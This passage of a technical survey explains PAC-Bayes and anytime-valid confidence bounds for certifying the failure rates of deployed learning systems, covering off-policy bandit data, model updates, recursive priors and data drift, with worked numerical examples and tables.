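If the smallest logging probability is 0.05, as when a system chooses uniformly among 20 actions, a weighted failure score can be as large as 20. In the running example at 10,000 observations, the range-based margin then grows 20-fold, from 2 percentage points to 40.

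The variance is much smaller than this range suggests. Since no weight exceeds 20, the expected square of a weighted failure score is at most 20 times its mean. For a risk of 2%, this limit is 0.4 per round. If we assume this variance bound, the martingale Bernstein inequality gives a margin of 3.0 points.

Bounding the risk only from above also allows a larger scale parameter λ. The Bernstein proof requires λ times each difference to be at most 1 but sets no lower limit. The difference R(θ) − wᵢ(θ)ℓᵢ never exceeds 1, however large the weight, because weighted losses cannot be negative, so we can use any λ up to 1. A two-sided bound would limit λ to 0.05. This limit hardly matters at 10,000 observations, but at 1,000 it would raise the margin from 9.6 to 17.4 points. The lemma behind the first version of the PAC-Bayes-Bernstein inequality, by Seldin and colleagues, is already one-sided.

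The variance bound of 0.4 assumes the 2% risk that we are trying to certify. Without that assumption, an operator can bound the variance by 20, or bound it by 20R(ρ) and solve for the risk, as with ordinary failure scores. The kl bound applies to the weighted losses divided by 20. The table gives the certificates for a weighted failure rate of 2%, using the best λ guessed in advance where a bound needs one.

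| Bound | Certified failure rate |
|---|---|
| Range only | 42% |
| Bernstein, variance of at most 20 | 23.4% |
| Bernstein, variance limited by the unknown risk | 8.1% |
| kl on losses divided by 20 | 7.1% |
| Bernstein, variance of 0.4 granted | 5.0% |

A certificate near 7% is about what the data can support. With uniform logging over 20 actions, a deterministic policy matches the logged action in about 500 of the 10,000 cases. If the operator had instead tested the policy directly on 500 cases and seen 2% failures, the kl bound would have given 6.5%.

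With λ fixed, Ville's inequality makes the range-based and Bernstein bounds hold at all times without changing these figures. The betting bound also applies to the losses divided by 20. It gives 7.2% and holds at all times too.

### Learning while acting

A system that learns during deployment has to balance trying poorly understood actions against using those that have worked. Bandit theorists measure its performance by regret, which here means the expected reward lost by not always taking the best action. (The imaginary bettor's regret was a different quantity.)

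To keep the weights bounded, the learner must give each of its K actions some minimum probability ε. This exploration can reduce expected reward by up to Kε per round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the range-based margin after t rounds is 1/(ε√t), while the Bernstein margin, which uses the variance, is 1/√(εt). Choosing ε so that the margin equals the reduction in reward gives a total regret of order K^(1/2)t^(3/4) with the range-based margin and K^(1/3)t^(2/3) with the Bernstein margin. Seldin and colleagues obtained the second rate in 2011, improving on the first, which came from their earlier work.

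The best possible worst-case rate is √(Kt). For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the three expressions are about 3,200, 1,000 and 320. The remaining gap comes from bounding the variance by 2/ε per round for every action, which is far too high for good actions because a successful learner takes them often. Seldin and co-authors later proved the √(Kt) rate, up to logarithmic factors, for a standard algorithm called EXP3, which gives actions exponentially more probability as their weighted rewards grow. Flynn and colleagues leave open whether the sharper variance bound in that proof is compatible with PAC-Bayes.

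With contexts, the number of possible policies grows very quickly. If there are N contexts and K actions, there are Kᴺ rules that assign one action to each context, and a uniform prior over them costs N log K nats. Seldin, Auer and colleagues (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Contextual Bandits*, reduced this cost for policies that make little use of the context. They used a prior for which

KL(ρ‖π) ≤ N · I(S;A) + K log N + K log K.

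I(S;A) is the mutual information between context and action, with all contexts weighted equally. It measures, in nats, how much knowing the context helps to predict the policy's action. It is zero for a policy that ignores the context and never exceeds log K. One prior with this property first draws the number of contexts assigned to each action, then draws uniformly from the rules with those counts. Simple rules, which use few actions, share their counts with fewer other rules, so each receives more weight.

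The operator can therefore give the system detailed contexts, such as a website visitor's town instead of country, and pay only for the detail that the policy uses. The resulting regret bound has the form

(1 + c)√(2(e − 2)(N · I(S;A) + K log N + K log K + log(2m/δ))/(tε)) + exploration and learning terms,

where c > 1 sets the spacing of a grid of λ values and m is roughly the number of values. It applies to one round. To cover all rounds, Seldin and colleagues divide δ among them with the crude union bound, as in their other bandit work.

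They compared the result with EXP4.P, the best algorithm they knew for the harder setting in which an adversary chooses the rewards. EXP4.P has the better guarantee for difficult problems because its regret grows as √t instead of t^(2/3). When the context is irrelevant, the new bound grows with the number of contexts N as √(log N) instead of √N. The new algorithm also needs only about K operations per round, where K is the number of actions. EXP4.P keeps a separate weight for each rule, and 100 contexts with 20 actions allow about 10¹³⁰ rules.

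Their experiment used these numbers of contexts and actions and ran for four million rounds. The best action in each context succeeded 60% of the time and the others 50%. In four versions of the problem, the best policy used 1, 3, 7 or all 20 actions. The algorithm had lower regret than a separate learner for each context in all but the hardest version, where it did almost as well.

The number of nats partly explains this pattern. The information term for the best policy is 0, 110, 195 or 300 nats, and the other two terms add 152, which gives totals of 152, 262, 347 and 452. A uniform prior would give 300 in every case, so the new prior gives a smaller total only for the two simplest problems. Seldin and colleagues note that their bound is mainly of interest when there are far more contexts than actions.

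The paper describes the regret bound as meaningful after one million rounds for the simplest problem and after four million for all of them. This is generous, because the first term of the bound alone still exceeds 0.3 after four million rounds, even though no action in the experiment could lose more than 0.1 per round compared with the best one.

### Experiments with logged data

Flynn and colleagues tested PAC-Bayes in bandit problems, both for limiting regret during learning and for certifying a policy from existing records, and got sharply different results for the two uses.

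The first test used ten actions with success probabilities drawn between 0 and 0.8, with one fixed at 0.8. It compared PAC-Bayes algorithms designed around the 2011 regret bounds with EXP3 and with UCB1, which takes the action with the highest upper confidence limit. The PAC-Bayes algorithms had much higher regret than EXP3 or UCB1. Their bounds were more than ten times the actual regret and, at 10,000 rounds, worse than assuming the maximum loss in every round. EXP3's regret was about 415, while even a hypothetical bound that relied on an unproved estimate of the variance gave about 4,500.

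The bounds for logged data were much better. In synthetic problems with 2 to 50 actions, the guarantees fell quickly as the number of actions grew, because uniform logging then gives each action a lower probability. The kl bound performed best, followed by the Bernstein bound, which is consistent with their better dependence on ε.

Flynn and colleagues also tried clipping, which caps each weight at a chosen value. Clipping makes the estimate less variable but biases it downwards. This bias was safe because they were certifying rewards, and a lower limit on the clipped reward is also a lower limit on the true one. Clipping improved the guarantees when the logging policy was not uniform. An operator who weights failures cannot safely clip them, because that would underestimate the failure rate. The operator can instead clip weighted successes and subtract the resulting lower limit from 1 to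 get an upper limit on the failure rate.

Another common estimate, weighted importance sampling, divides the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights. Flynn and colleagues found no way to use it in a certificate, because they knew of no bound on its bias that could be computed from the data without further assumptions.

The final test used four classification data sets with 10 or 11 classes, turned into bandit problems. The system saw an example, chose a label and learned only whether the label was right. The policies were neural networks with two hidden layers of 200 units. The method used half of the records to choose a prior and a clipping limit, and the other half to train the posterior and compute the kl bound. On PenDigits, a data set of handwritten digits, the learned policy had an expected reward of 0.94, and the bound certified a reward of at least 0.91.

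They compared this method with two others that trained on part of the data and computed a bound on the rest. The PAC-Bayes method gave tighter guarantees in every case but one, where it tied with one of the others, and its policies earned competitive rewards. Much of its success depends on the prior. In the synthetic contextual problem, a prior learned from part of the data gave better bounds than any of the more elaborate methods they tried. An operator who wants guarantees this tight therefore has to set aside some data to learn the prior.

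### Logarithmic smoothing

Clipping leaves a weight just below the limit unchanged but sharply reduces a much larger one. Otmane Sakhi and co-authors proposed a gentler correction in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024). It replaces a weighted reward X with log(1 + λX)/λ. With λ = 0.01, a weighted reward of 20 counts as 18.2, and one of 1,000 counts as 240.

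The method comes from a short supermartingale argument. Let sᵢ be 1 if the action in round i succeeds and 0 otherwise, and let Xᵢ(θ) = wᵢ(θ)sᵢ. Write Sᵢ(θ) for the mean of Xᵢ(θ) given the past, which is the success probability of θ. Then

E[(1 + λXᵢ(θ))exp(−λSᵢ(θ)) | past] = (1 + λSᵢ(θ))exp(−λSᵢ(θ)) ≤ 1,

because 1 + y ≤ eʸ. Multiplying these factors over the rounds gives a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, with no upper limit on the weights.

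The argument then averages over a posterior on rules that take one definite action in each context. Such a posterior defines a randomised policy, which takes action a in context x with the total posterior probability ρ(a|x) of the rules that choose a. Any randomised policy can be written this way, a result that Haddouche and Sakhi (2026), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, credit to *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (2022). The master theorem now gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t and all posteriors at once,

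success rate ≥ (1/(λt))Σ ρ(aᵢ|xᵢ)log(1 + λsᵢ/bᵢ(aᵢ|xᵢ)) − (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/(λt).

The bound in the 2024 paper holds for a single batch of records and one logging policy. Haddouche and Sakhi used Ville's inequality to extend it to a system that repeatedly updates its policy and keeps learning from all its past records. They also gave a version in which the distribution of contexts may change arbitrarily.

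When failures are rare, weighting successes gives a looser bound than weighting failures. In the running example with uniform logging over 20 actions, the best λ is about 0.01 and the certified success rate is 81.3%. The failure rate may therefore be as high as 18.7%, compared with 7.2% from the betting bound on weighted failures. The gap arises because almost every matching action succeeds, so weighted successes vary far more than weighted failures. However, the smoothed bound can be computed without knowing the smallest logging probability.

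The smoothed estimate can also be used to select a policy from a finite list. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* chooses the policy with the best estimate, because the rest of the bound is the same for every policy on the list. The guarantee requires only that the logging policy cover the actions of the best policy, and it is stronger when the two policies are similar.

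Haddouche and Sakhi tested the sequential method on labelled image data sets. A correct label earned a reward with probability 80% and a wrong one with probability 20%. They kept the total number of interactions fixed but varied the number of batches, updating the policy after each batch. The table shows the average rewards of the final policies for the basic method and an adjusted one described below.

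| Batches | MNIST, basic | MNIST, adjusted | CIFAR100, basic | CIFAR100, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.674 | 0.678 | 0.197 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 0.758 | 0.766 | 0.344 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.789 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

MNIST has 10 labels and CIFAR100 has 100. Random guessing would earn 0.26 on MNIST and 0.206 on CIFAR100, so the CIFAR100 policy learned almost nothing from a single batch. With more batches, the improved policy collects more records of good actions, which helps later updates. On MNIST, the policies are close to the maximum reward of 0.8 after ten batches. In a further comparison on four data sets, both methods also did better than SCRM, a 2023 method that learns only from the latest batch. These results measure the policies' rewards, not the tightness of their certificates.

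The adjusted method bounds the difference between a new policy's risk and the average risk of the policies deployed so far. The basic method leaves some error even when the logging policy is already the best. The adjustment removes this error, so the system can approach the best policy faster. With batches of m interactions, the gap after k + 1 batches is at most a constant times 1/(√m(k + 1)^α), for any α below 1. The guarantee assumes that the best action is clearly better than the others in at least some contexts, and that every policy gives the best action some minimum probability.

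The constant is large, about 22,000 for the reward gap in the experiments if the minimum probability is one half, α is 0.75 and the KL divergence is 5 nats. With batches of 10,000 interactions, the bound on the gap would fall below 1 only after about 1,350 batches. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the adjusted method than the rate is.

Haddouche and Sakhi get a convergence rate of 1/√t for the basic method by setting λ to 1/√t, but the theorem requires a λ fixed in advance. The rate therefore also applies only at the sample size for which the operator tuned λ, although the certificate holds at all times. A list of λ values or stitching would remove most of this restriction, as for the other supermartingale bounds.

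### Following one policy without a prior

An operator who has already chosen a candidate policy does not need a bound that holds for every posterior. In the running example, removing the 5 nats of KL divergence from the smoothed bound lowers the limit on the failure rate from 18.7% to 12.4%. But the operator must choose the candidate before collecting the records used to assess it.

*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) used betting to construct intervals for this situation that hold at all times. The intervals were tight in experiments, but their width remained an open theoretical question. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, extended the method to logging policies that learn and to weights with no known maximum. Some of their intervals shrink like √(log log t/t) if the weighted rewards are well behaved, such as independent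 draws with a finite second moment.

They give the example of a trial that assigns a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most weights for the new treatment are then 5, while a few can be 1,000. An interval based on the range of the weights would have to allow for 1,000 throughout. Their intervals depend on the observed variance instead.

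If the weights have no known maximum, a bettor cannot safely bet on low outcomes, because one very large weighted outcome could lose them more money than they have. Betting on high outcomes is safe because no outcome is below zero. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore get an upper limit on the failure rate by weighting successes, finding a lower limit on the success rate and subtracting it from 1. Logarithmic smoothing works in the same direction. If the operator knows the smallest logging probability and failures are rare, weighting failures is better.

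They reduce the variance further with a "doubly robust" estimate. It starts from a model's prediction of the reward for each action, averaged according to the target policy, and adds the weighted difference between the actual and predicted reward. If the logging probabilities are correct, the estimate has the right mean even if the model is bad. A good model reduces the variance because the differences being weighted are small. They limit the predictions when the weights are large, to keep the bettor's money from going negative. In their simulations with easily predicted rewards, this estimate gave narrower intervals than weighting alone in large samples, but wider intervals in small samples. Flynn and colleagues list PAC-Bayes bounds for this estimate as future work.

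Waudby-Smith and colleagues recommend such intervals for gated deployment, in which a new policy replaces the current one as soon as the data show that it is better.

The estimate shows how the new policy would have done if it had been in charge from the start only if past actions do not influence later contexts or the rewards that actions bring. A help desk may violate this condition, because a customer whose complaint goes to the wrong department may return with a harder one. The intervals then still cover a well-defined average, but it measures how the new policy would do in each round given the old policy's earlier actions.

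### Zero and unknown probabilities

If the logging policy never takes an action, its records contain no information about that action. Suppose the new policy would take such actions in 3% of cases. The weighted failures leave these cases out, so the certificate could be three percentage points too low, however much data the operator collects. Weighting successes is safer because it counts the missing cases as failures. The resulting lower limit on the success rate remains valid, though it may be pessimistic.

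Waudby-Smith and colleagues point out that this rules out algorithms such as UCB1 as logging policies. Given the past, UCB1 chooses one action with certainty, so every other action has probability zero. Thompson sampling avoids the problem in principle, because it picks each action with that action's current posterior probability of being the best. But the weights require these probabilities, which can be hard to compute.

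Flynn and colleagues assume throughout that the logging probabilities are known. If the recorded probability of an action is 10% but the system takes it 5% of the time, that action's weights are half as large as they should be. A true failure rate of 2% then looks like 1%, and more data make the estimate more precise without correcting it. If the operator can show that no recorded probability is more than c times the true one, multiplying the certified failure rate by c restores a valid limit. In the running example, c = 2 would raise the limit from 7.2% to 14.4%.

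Estimating the probabilities from the records does not by itself provide such a factor. The bias of a doubly robust estimate then depends on the product of two errors, one in the estimated probabilities and one in the predicted rewards. This product may be small, but a certificate needs an upper limit on it, and neither error is observable.

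## What happens to the certificate when the model is updated?

Operators retrain, patch and replace deployed systems, often in response to the same outcomes used to compute the certificate. If only the posterior changes, the time-uniform bounds already cover the update. If the operator chooses each new version before seeing the next case, a bound with no KL divergence limits the average risk of the versions deployed. But if the operator fits a new prior to the data, the bound can use only cases that arrive after that.

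### Moving the posterior under a fixed prior

The master theorem of Chugg and colleagues holds for all posteriors at all times, so it covers any sequence of posteriors. The only KL divergence in each certificate is between the current posterior and the prior, no matter how many updates came before. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses this to monitor training, choose among saved versions of a network and stop at a data-dependent time.

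With a uniform prior over K candidate models, the operator can switch models every day and the KL term in the bound stays at log K nats. The 5 nats in the running example would allow unlimited switching among 148 candidates. But the operator needs the current model's losses on all earlier cases, which may mean running it on stored inputs.

Li and Long measured how often a standard error limit fails when it makes no allowance for selection. They used recorded answers from OpenAI's language model gpt-4.1-mini to school mathematics problems under 25 recipes. In each of 3,000 random samples of 150 problems, they picked the recipe with the fewest errors and computed a 95% upper limit on its error rate, using a standard method meant for a single recipe. The recipe's error rate on the remaining problems exceeded this limit in 22.5% of samples. Across this and three other sets of recipes, their PAC-Bayes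 certificate never failed in 12,000 samples, partly because it is much wider than necessary.

The prior can favour some candidates over others. In another experiment, Li and Long gave half the prior weight to a family of default recipes and a tenth to each of five experimental families. As the number of recipes grew from 337 to 2,787, the limit for the best default recipe stayed at 19.9%, whereas under a uniform prior it rose from 20.3% to 21.2%. An operator could likewise reserve some prior weight for future models, and assign a share of it to a new model if neither the model's training nor the decision to include it used the deployment data.

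For a neural network, the prior is usually a normal distribution over the weights. Any single setting of the weights then has prior probability zero, so a posterior concentrated on one trained network has infinite KL divergence from the prior and gives no certificate. Storing the weights at finite precision makes the divergence finite but hardly helps. With 16 bits per weight and a uniform prior over all possible networks, the divergence is about 11 nats per weight, or 11 million nats for a million weights.

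The usual solution is to make the posterior a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. If the prior and posterior have the same standard deviation σ and their centres are a distance d apart, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²). The certificate then covers a network that adds fresh random noise to its weights for each case, not the trained network. Reducing the posterior's noise brings this network closer to the trained one but raises the KL divergence. If the posterior has a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, the KL divergence is 1.8 nats per weight even when training has not moved the centre.

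### Certifying the versions actually deployed

An operator who only wants to know how the deployed versions have performed can avoid the KL divergence. Let θᵢ be the version in service at case i, and suppose the operator fixes it using only earlier cases. The differences Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ℓᵢ(θᵢ) then form a martingale difference sequence, even though the model keeps changing. There is only one such sequence, so the bound needs no allowance for selection. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all t at once,

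(1/t)ΣRᵢ(θᵢ) ≤ (1/t)Σℓᵢ(θᵢ) + λ/8 + log(1/δ)/(λt).

This follows from Chugg and colleagues' version of the time-uniform Catoni bound for predictable losses. In the running example at 10,000 observations, removing the 5 nats lowers the certificate from 4.0% to 3.2%. The sharper bound with a fixed λ gives 2.4% instead of 2.6%. The size of the model, the training method and the number of updates make no difference.

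The operator must score each case with the version that handled it. If the operator retrains the system on its failures and then rescores those cases with the new version, the guarantee no longer holds, because the new version depends on the outcomes it is scored on.

The bound limits the average conditional risk of all versions so far, which can differ greatly from the risk of the latest one. Suppose ten versions each handle 1,000 cases. The first nine fail on 1.5% of cases, but the tenth fails on 6.5%. The average is 2%, so a certificate of 2.4% is correct even though the latest version fails at almost three times that rate.

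The operator can certify the tenth version using that version's own 1,000 cases. If the version fails on 65 of them, the limit is 8.6% with the best λ, or 10.0% if the k-th version's share of δ is δ/(k(k + 1)), so that the certificates for all versions hold simultaneously.

*Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) considers moving from a bound on the average to one on the latest version by subtracting the cumulative bound for n − 1 cases from the one for n. The paper acknowledges that this derivation is not valid, because the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound on the difference.

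If the data come from one unchanging source, an operator who picks one of the t versions uniformly at random gets a system whose expected risk equals the average. Learning theorists call this online-to-batch conversion. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) uses a martingale argument of this kind to bound the average risk of predictors trained on successively longer parts of a data set. Regret-based online PAC-Bayes methods, such as the one in *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time*, also control cumulative loss.

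The operator can still choose among K rules for updating the model, such as "retrain every week on the latest 10,000 cases". The prior would be a distribution over these rules. If the operator can compute the losses each rule would have incurred, log K nats are enough to account for the choice, however many networks the rules produce.

### Fitting a new prior to the data

As training moves the posterior away from the prior, the KL divergence between them can grow large enough to make the certificate uninformative. A new prior centred on last month's model would remove most of the divergence. In an earlier example, Balsubramani got a tight certificate for a large network only with a prior centred on its pretrained weights.

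The new prior may already contain the selection that the KL divergence is meant to account for. Li and Long show that even unlabelled inputs can cause this problem. Their example is a recipe that gives the right answer on every input in the test sample and the wrong answer everywhere else. Someone who has seen the inputs could put all the prior weight on this recipe. The KL divergence and the empirical risk would then both be zero, while the true risk would be 100%.

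Theorem 6.5 in the January 2024 version of the paper by Chugg and colleagues allows the prior to change during the data stream, with a small logarithmic penalty. After the first change, the bound contains log(6/δ), which is 4.8 nats for δ = 0.05. But the theorem's supermartingale still includes the cases from before the change, and the new prior may depend on them.

A simple test shows that the stated bound fails. Take 10,000 predictors whose failures are independent tosses of a fair coin, so that each has a true risk of 50%. After 100 cases, the best-looking predictor will typically have about 31 failures. The operator now puts all the weight of the new prior on this predictor and uses the same distribution as the posterior, so the KL divergence is zero. With the range-based process and λ = 0.62, chosen beforehand, the margin is

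0.62/8 + 4.8/(0.62 × 100) = 15.5 percentage points.

The certificate is therefore about 46.5%, below the true risk of 50%. The certificate is false whenever the best predictor has at most 34 failures, which happens more than 99.9% of the time. If the operator waits for one more case before computing the certificate, it is still false about 99% of the time.

The proof fails because the operator picked the winning bettor in hindsight, as in the earlier coin-toss example. The winner's log-wealth is about 7 nats here, and it grows roughly like log K as predictors are added, given enough cases and a suitable λ, so replacing 6 with a larger constant would not repair the theorem. No correction seems to have been published.

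The original uniform prior gives a valid bound for the same choice. The KL divergence from that prior is log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, and the best λ gives a certificate of 55.7%.

### Starting again after the change

The safe way to renew the prior is to restart the supermartingale at 1 and use only later cases. Suppose the operator adopts a second prior π₂ after case s. Given the record up to then, π₂ is fixed, so the master theorem applies to the rest of the stream. With a share δ/6 of the failure probability, the following holds for all t > s and all posteriors at once:

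average conditional risk from s + 1 to t ≤ average loss over the same cases + λ/8 + (KL(ρ‖π₂) + log(6/δ))/(λ(t − s)).

The operator may choose s based on the data and may reset λ at that point. If the k-th prior receives a share δ/(k(k + 1)), the bounds for all priors hold simultaneously. The original prior has a share of δ/2 and remains usable, so the operator can compute both bounds.

Restarting is worthwhile only if it reduces the divergence between the posterior and the prior enough to make up for the lost data. Suppose the operator renews the prior after 5,000 of 10,000 cases and the posterior stays at the new prior. With the best λ, the later cases give a margin of 2.2 percentage points. Keeping the original prior and all 10,000 cases gives 2.1 points if the posterior is 5 nats from that prior and 5.2 points if it is 50 nats away. Restarting therefore gives a smaller margin only when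 the posterior is more than about 6 nats from the original prior.

### Recursive PAC-Bayes

After several restarts, each certificate depends only on the latest batch of data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, found a way to keep using the earlier data. Let π be the distribution learned in the previous round and ρ the new posterior. For any number γ, the risk can be written as

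R(ρ) = [R(ρ) − γR(π)] + γR(π).

The bounds on the two parts can use different data. In the term γR(π), π was itself a posterior relative to an earlier prior, so a PAC-Bayes bound with that earlier prior can limit R(π) using all the data, including the cases that shaped π. The bound on the part in brackets, called the excess risk, uses π as the prior and only cases that did not contribute to π. Applying the same split to R(π) extends the method to any number of rounds.

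Estimating the excess risk requires running the old and new predictors on the same cases. With γ = ½, each case scores −½ if only the old predictor fails, 0 if neither fails, ½ if both fail and 1 if only the new one fails. The kl bound is loose for scores with more than two values, so Wu and colleagues rewrite the average score as

−½ + ½[P(not only the old fails) + P(the new fails) + P(only the new fails)].

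Each of these is the probability of a yes-or-no event, and the kl bound applies to all three. In each round, the new certificate is the bound on the excess risk plus half the previous certificate. After eight rounds, the first certificate contributes only 1/128 of its value, so a poor first prior does little harm.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), which each have 60,000 training images. They doubled the batch size in most rounds, so that half the data remained for the last round, and compared the results with those of three earlier methods. The table gives averages over five runs, with bounds that hold at 96.5% confidence.

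| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior independent of the data | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Prior learned from half the data | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| The same, with excess loss relative to a reference predictor | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, 2 rounds | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
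| Recursive, 4 rounds | 10.9% | 20.3% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Recursive, 8 rounds | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

More rounds improved both the predictors and their bounds. On MNIST, the KL divergence fell from about 1,800 nats in the second round to 18 in the eighth. But these classifiers are weak compared with ordinary networks, which misclassify fewer than 2% of MNIST digits.

In these experiments, the gain shown in the table comes from training in several rounds rather than from combining the rounds in the final recursive bound. The first seven rounds used only half the data, so the distribution from the seventh round is a valid prior for an ordinary kl bound on the other half. With the reported KL divergences and training errors, this simpler bound would be about 12.0% on MNIST and 20.3% on Fashion-MNIST, tighter than the recursive bound on both. The same calculation reproduces the published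 bounds for the method in the table's second row to within about 0.1 percentage points.

The decomposition is more useful if the new version has handled few cases and rarely fails where the old one succeeds. With γ = 1, it gives

risk of the new version ≤ risk of the old version + P(only the new version fails).

Suppose the old version is the one in the running example, which failed on 2% of 10,000 cases. The operator patches it and runs both versions on the next 200 cases. Both fail on the same four. With δ divided equally between the two terms, the limits are 2.8% and 1.8%, so the certificate for the patched version is 4.6%. The 200 cases alone would give a certificate of 5.4%.

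*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) states the recursion for general losses and applies it to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by acting and receiving rewards.

Recursive PAC-Bayes trains sequentially, but its bound is not time-uniform. The theorem requires the sample size, the number of rounds and the division into batches to be fixed in advance, and even the first round's bound uses the complete data set. Wu and colleagues leave data that arrive over time to future work. One option is the union bound in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, which can extend each round's fixed-time bound to all sample sizes.

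Betting bounds should loosen the certificate less. For independent data, the operator could use one for each probability in the recursion, starting it once its prior is fixed and giving round k a share δ/(k(k + 1)) of the failure probability. All the bounds would then hold simultaneously at all times, and the number of rounds would not need to be fixed in advance. In the eighth round of the MNIST experiment, this would add only about 2 nats to each kl bound.

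Either version still requires the data source to stay the same. R(π) appears twice in the decomposition, estimated once from all the data and once from only the later cases. The two terms cancel only if the old version's risk is the same in both sets of cases.

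## What does the certificate mean when deployment data drift?

When the data source changes, a forward supermartingale bound with a constant λ still limits the average conditional risk of the cases handled so far, but not the risk of the latest or next case.

### A correct certificate for a failing system

Suppose a system fails on 1% of its first 9,000 uses. Its inputs then change, and it fails on 10% of later uses. The operator fixed the system in advance, so the bound contains no KL divergence. The table gives the certificates from the sharper bound with λ fixed at 0.18 and δ at 0.05, assuming the observed failures match their expected number.

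| Uses so far | Current failure rate | Average failure rate so far | Certified limit on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 9,100 | 10% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 9,500 | 10% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| 20,000 | 10% | 6.0% | 6.6% |

Every certificate in the table is correct, but reading the 2.3% at 10,000 uses as the present failure rate understates that rate by a factor of more than four. The certificate also reacts more slowly the longer the system has run. After 90,000 uses at a 1% rate instead of 9,000, another 1,000 uses at the 10% rate would raise the average only from 1.0% to 1.1%.

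The certificate bounds the risk of recent uses only loosely. It allows about 225 expected failures in total, and risks cannot be negative, so the average risk over the last 1,000 uses is at most about 23%.

The operator can no longer quote the lowest limit issued so far, because at 10,000 uses it would still be 1.3%, which is too low even for the average.

### Which bounds survive a changing risk

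The time-uniform and kl bounds differ in what they need.

| Bound | What it limits if the conditional risk changes |
|---|---|
| Range-based, Bernstein and sharper bounds with a constant λ | The plain average |
| Normal mixtures, stitching and short lists of constant λ values | The plain average |
| Empirical Bernstein confidence sequence of Howard and colleagues | The plain average |
| Bounds whose λ falls from case to case | An average that gives early cases more weight |
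| Betting bounds and the kl bound for martingales | Nothing as stated, because the proofs need a constant conditional risk |
| Stitched kl bound | Nothing as stated, because the proof needs independent draws from one source |

In the example, weights that fall like 1/√i would give an average of about 1.5% at 10,000 uses instead of 1.9%. The kl bound is slightly more robust than it appears in the table. A theorem that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1956 implies that the fixed-time version also holds for the average if failures are independent and their probabilities follow a schedule set in advance.

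A bound that remains valid under drift does not necessarily give a looser certificate. In the running example, one such bound, which uses a list of seven λ values, was tighter than the betting bound.

Some recent papers state their assumptions about the conditional mean explicitly. The intervals in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) approach the width given by the law of the iterated logarithm, but the paper assumes a constant conditional mean and claims no coverage for an average of changing means. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) gives a procedure that either issues a set of plausible values for the next observation or abstains, and limits how often the sets have missed so far. The procedure requires a confidence sequence that allows the conditional mean to change, and any such sequence will do.

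The empirical Bernstein sequence of Howard and colleagues has this property, and it learns the variance from the data. Let p̂ᵢ be a prediction of the loss on case i, made before the case arrives, and write ψ(λ) for −log(1 − λ) − λ. The proof starts from an inequality that holds for x ≥ −1 and 0 ≤ λ < 1:

exp(λx − ψ(λ)x²) ≤ 1 + λx.

Setting x = p̂ᵢ − ℓᵢ and taking the expected value given the past turns the right-hand side into 1 + λ(p̂ᵢ − Rᵢ), which is at most exp(λ(p̂ᵢ − Rᵢ)). Dividing by this exponential gives

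E[exp(λ(Rᵢ − ℓᵢ) − ψ(λ)(ℓᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²) | past] ≤ 1.

The products of these factors form a nonnegative supermartingale, and the proof does not require Rᵢ to stay the same. Bad predictions make the interval wider, but it remains valid.

In the drift example, if the operator predicts each loss as the average of the earlier losses, the squared errors add up to about 186 after 10,000 uses. The closed formula of Howard and colleagues then gives an average failure rate of 1.9% ± 0.74 percentage points, with 95% confidence at all times. Even if the operator knew each use's failure probability exactly, the margin would shrink only to 0.73 points, because most of the variance comes from the failures themselves.

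Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, swap the roles of λ and the prediction error in the same inequality, which lets them mix over the free parameter with a normal distribution. In their experiments, this gave the tightest closed formula they had found for changing means, at sample sizes up to about a million. It works less well when failures are rare. For a steady failure rate of 2%, their formula for the limiting width gives an interval almost 2.5 times as wide as one from a comparable bound that assumes the variance is known.

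### The price of a shorter memory

An operator who wants to bound recent risk can restart the supermartingale, as after a change of prior, so that the bound covers only the average risk since the restart. Restarting also widens the margin, which is roughly √(2p·log(1/δ)/m) for m cases and a failure rate near p. Keeping only a tenth of the data makes the margin about three times as wide.

An endless series of separate windows is certain to produce a false certificate eventually if each window has the same positive chance of producing one and the outcomes are independent. To cover all windows at once, the operator can set the allowed failure probability for the k-th window to δ/(k(k + 1)). The table applies this to blocks of 1,000 uses, with the best λ for each block guessed in advance.

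| Record used | Certificate at 9,000 uses | Certificate at 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| All uses since the start | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Latest block of 1,000 | 2.7% | 14.1% |

The blocks reveal the problem, but their certificate is twice as high as it needs to be while the system works well.

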